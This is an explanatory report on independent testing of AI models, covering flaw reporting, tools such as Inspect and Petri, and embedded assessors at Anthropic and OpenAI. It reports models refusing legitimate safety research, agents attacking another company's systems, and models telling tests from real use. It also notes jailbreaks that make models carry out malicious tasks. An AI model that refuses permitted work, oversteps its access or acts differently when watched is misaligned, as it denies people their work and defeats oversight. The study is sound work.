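A standard form for reporting faults helps because a screenshot of one bad reply contains little of the information a company needs to fix the problem. An engineer needs the full conversation, the version of the system that produced it, the rule the reply broke and the number of attempts it took. A fault that appears in 40 of 200 attempts may call for retraining, while one that appears once may be impossible to reproduce.

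Shared infrastructure has been requested because a jailbreak found on one company's chatbot may work on several others, whereas an ordinary software bug usually affects only one program and those that reuse its code. A tester who reports a jailbreak to a single company leaves the rest exposed, and may not know whom to contact at each of them. Sending a working attack to many companies also makes a leak more likely, so a shared system would need to strictly control who receives the details.

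The paper has 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. In their announcement, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) still called on developers to invest in the needs of independent researchers, so the 2024 proposal had evidently not been enough. HackerOne backed the paper in a post by Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Both are also among the paper's authors, and HackerOne sells disclosure programmes, so its support is not independent, though it has long experience running such programmes for software. In January 2026 HackerOne published standard safe-harbour wording for AI research that companies can adopt.

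Companies have also invited outsiders to attack particular systems, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. An invitation removes the legal doubt only for the questions the company has chosen. By late 2026, the largest new commitments to outside testing were agreements with a few selected organisations, which do not help researchers who have no invitation.

### Open tools for closed models

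Testers with access to a closed model no longer need to write all their own software. Inspect, which the UK's AISI released as open-source in 2024, divides a test into a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a method of scoring the answers. The procedure can be a single question or a long exercise in which the model uses tools inside an isolated computer. Inspect connects to many companies' models, so a tester can run the same test on several closed ones. It can also save a full record of each exchange for others to check.

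AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI used Inspect to build AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of 110 malicious tasks for models that can use tools, covering crimes such as fraud and harassment. Leading models often carried out these tasks without any jailbreak. GPT-4o refused only about half of them, and with a simple jailbreak template it refused only about one in seven. Those models are now old, but other researchers can run most of the same tasks on new ones.

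Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher uses ordinary language to describe a situation to explore. One language model, the auditor, plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Another, the judge, reads the transcripts and scores them for behaviour such as deception, so that the researcher can start with the most worrying ones. Because the auditor and judge are both language models, they can miss faults or report ones that don't exist, and a judge from the same family as the tested model may be too lenient.

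AISI built on Petri to test whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with legitimate safety research. Both models could also distinguish tests from real use when AISI asked them to. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, so the lack of confirmed sabotage is less reassuring.

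These tools make outside tests cheaper and easier to repeat. They don't reveal a company's filters or logs, and a company can still ban a tester who uses them.

### Why companies admitted assessors

Companies had let selected outsiders test their models for years. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of skills such as hacking and tendencies such as deception.

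Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests shortly before release are not enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that some of the worst failures could happen while a company is still using a model internally. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which tests of the model alone cannot check. Apollo cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. The problem arose much earlier in development than the point at which outsiders would normally have tested the model.

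In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside assessors ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge that month. Both companies then published terms setting out what this access involves.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was bringing in a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly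 whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations taking part. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles already included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable when others could exploit a weakness, and is much like the 90 days that security researchers usually allow.

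| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; statements by staff only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
| METR | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Its own findings, under the general terms |
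| Transluce | A handful of models, their written reasoning, and selected tests of whether they deceive or manipulate | Its own report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from the work, whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and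 what OpenAI declined.

Critics had expected more after Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's staff. None can read its internal Slack messages, where assessors might find problems no one had thought to mention. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most to report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

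Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He says Goodfire's role looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a company. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, Anthropic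 can end METR's access whenever it likes.

METR's first reports after the October announcement contain some evidence for both critics and supporters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR was evidently free to disagree publicly with Anthropic on a point that matters to the company.

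METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other companies speed up their own AI development. It had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, although its October announcement had listed only narrow categories for redaction. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

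### Selected access compared with open release

When a developer publishes a model or dataset, anyone can examine it, including people the developer would not have invited. The Stanford team found illegal images in LAION-5B this way. A company that selects its assessors also chooses what they study. OpenAI's first four agreements focus on whether models act against their developers during training and internal use, and none covers whether OpenAI's filters wrongly block people who write in a dialect. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers with friends at a company found it easier to get into its access programmes. But an open release gives attackers access too, while a company can keep out people it has reason to distrust.

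Embedded assessors can look deeper into a company's conduct than anyone who downloads a model. They can read monitoring records, study versions that the public will never use, and ask an engineer why a test was dropped. But a downloaded model lets a researcher change one part at a time and repeat an experiment for years, whereas Transluce has six weeks. Other researchers also can't repeat an embedded assessment to check its result. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed the importance of repeatable tests in comments reported by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

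Researchers who study an open model can publish what they like, within the law and the terms of its licence, but embedded assessors have to negotiate what they can publish. The restrictions can cover even small details. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have the right to say when something has been left out. This is the most valuable protection in these agreements, because without it a reader could mistake a heavily edited report for a complete one.

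A company can repair a closed chatbot for all its users at once, as it can a hosted filter, so persuading the company may achieve far more than publishing a repaired copy of an open model. But an assessor cannot force the company to act. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations but only eight of the 17 overall. Transluce can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its findings without redactions. The committee can press OpenAI to act on a fault that the public never hears about, but users would have no way to check whether it had.
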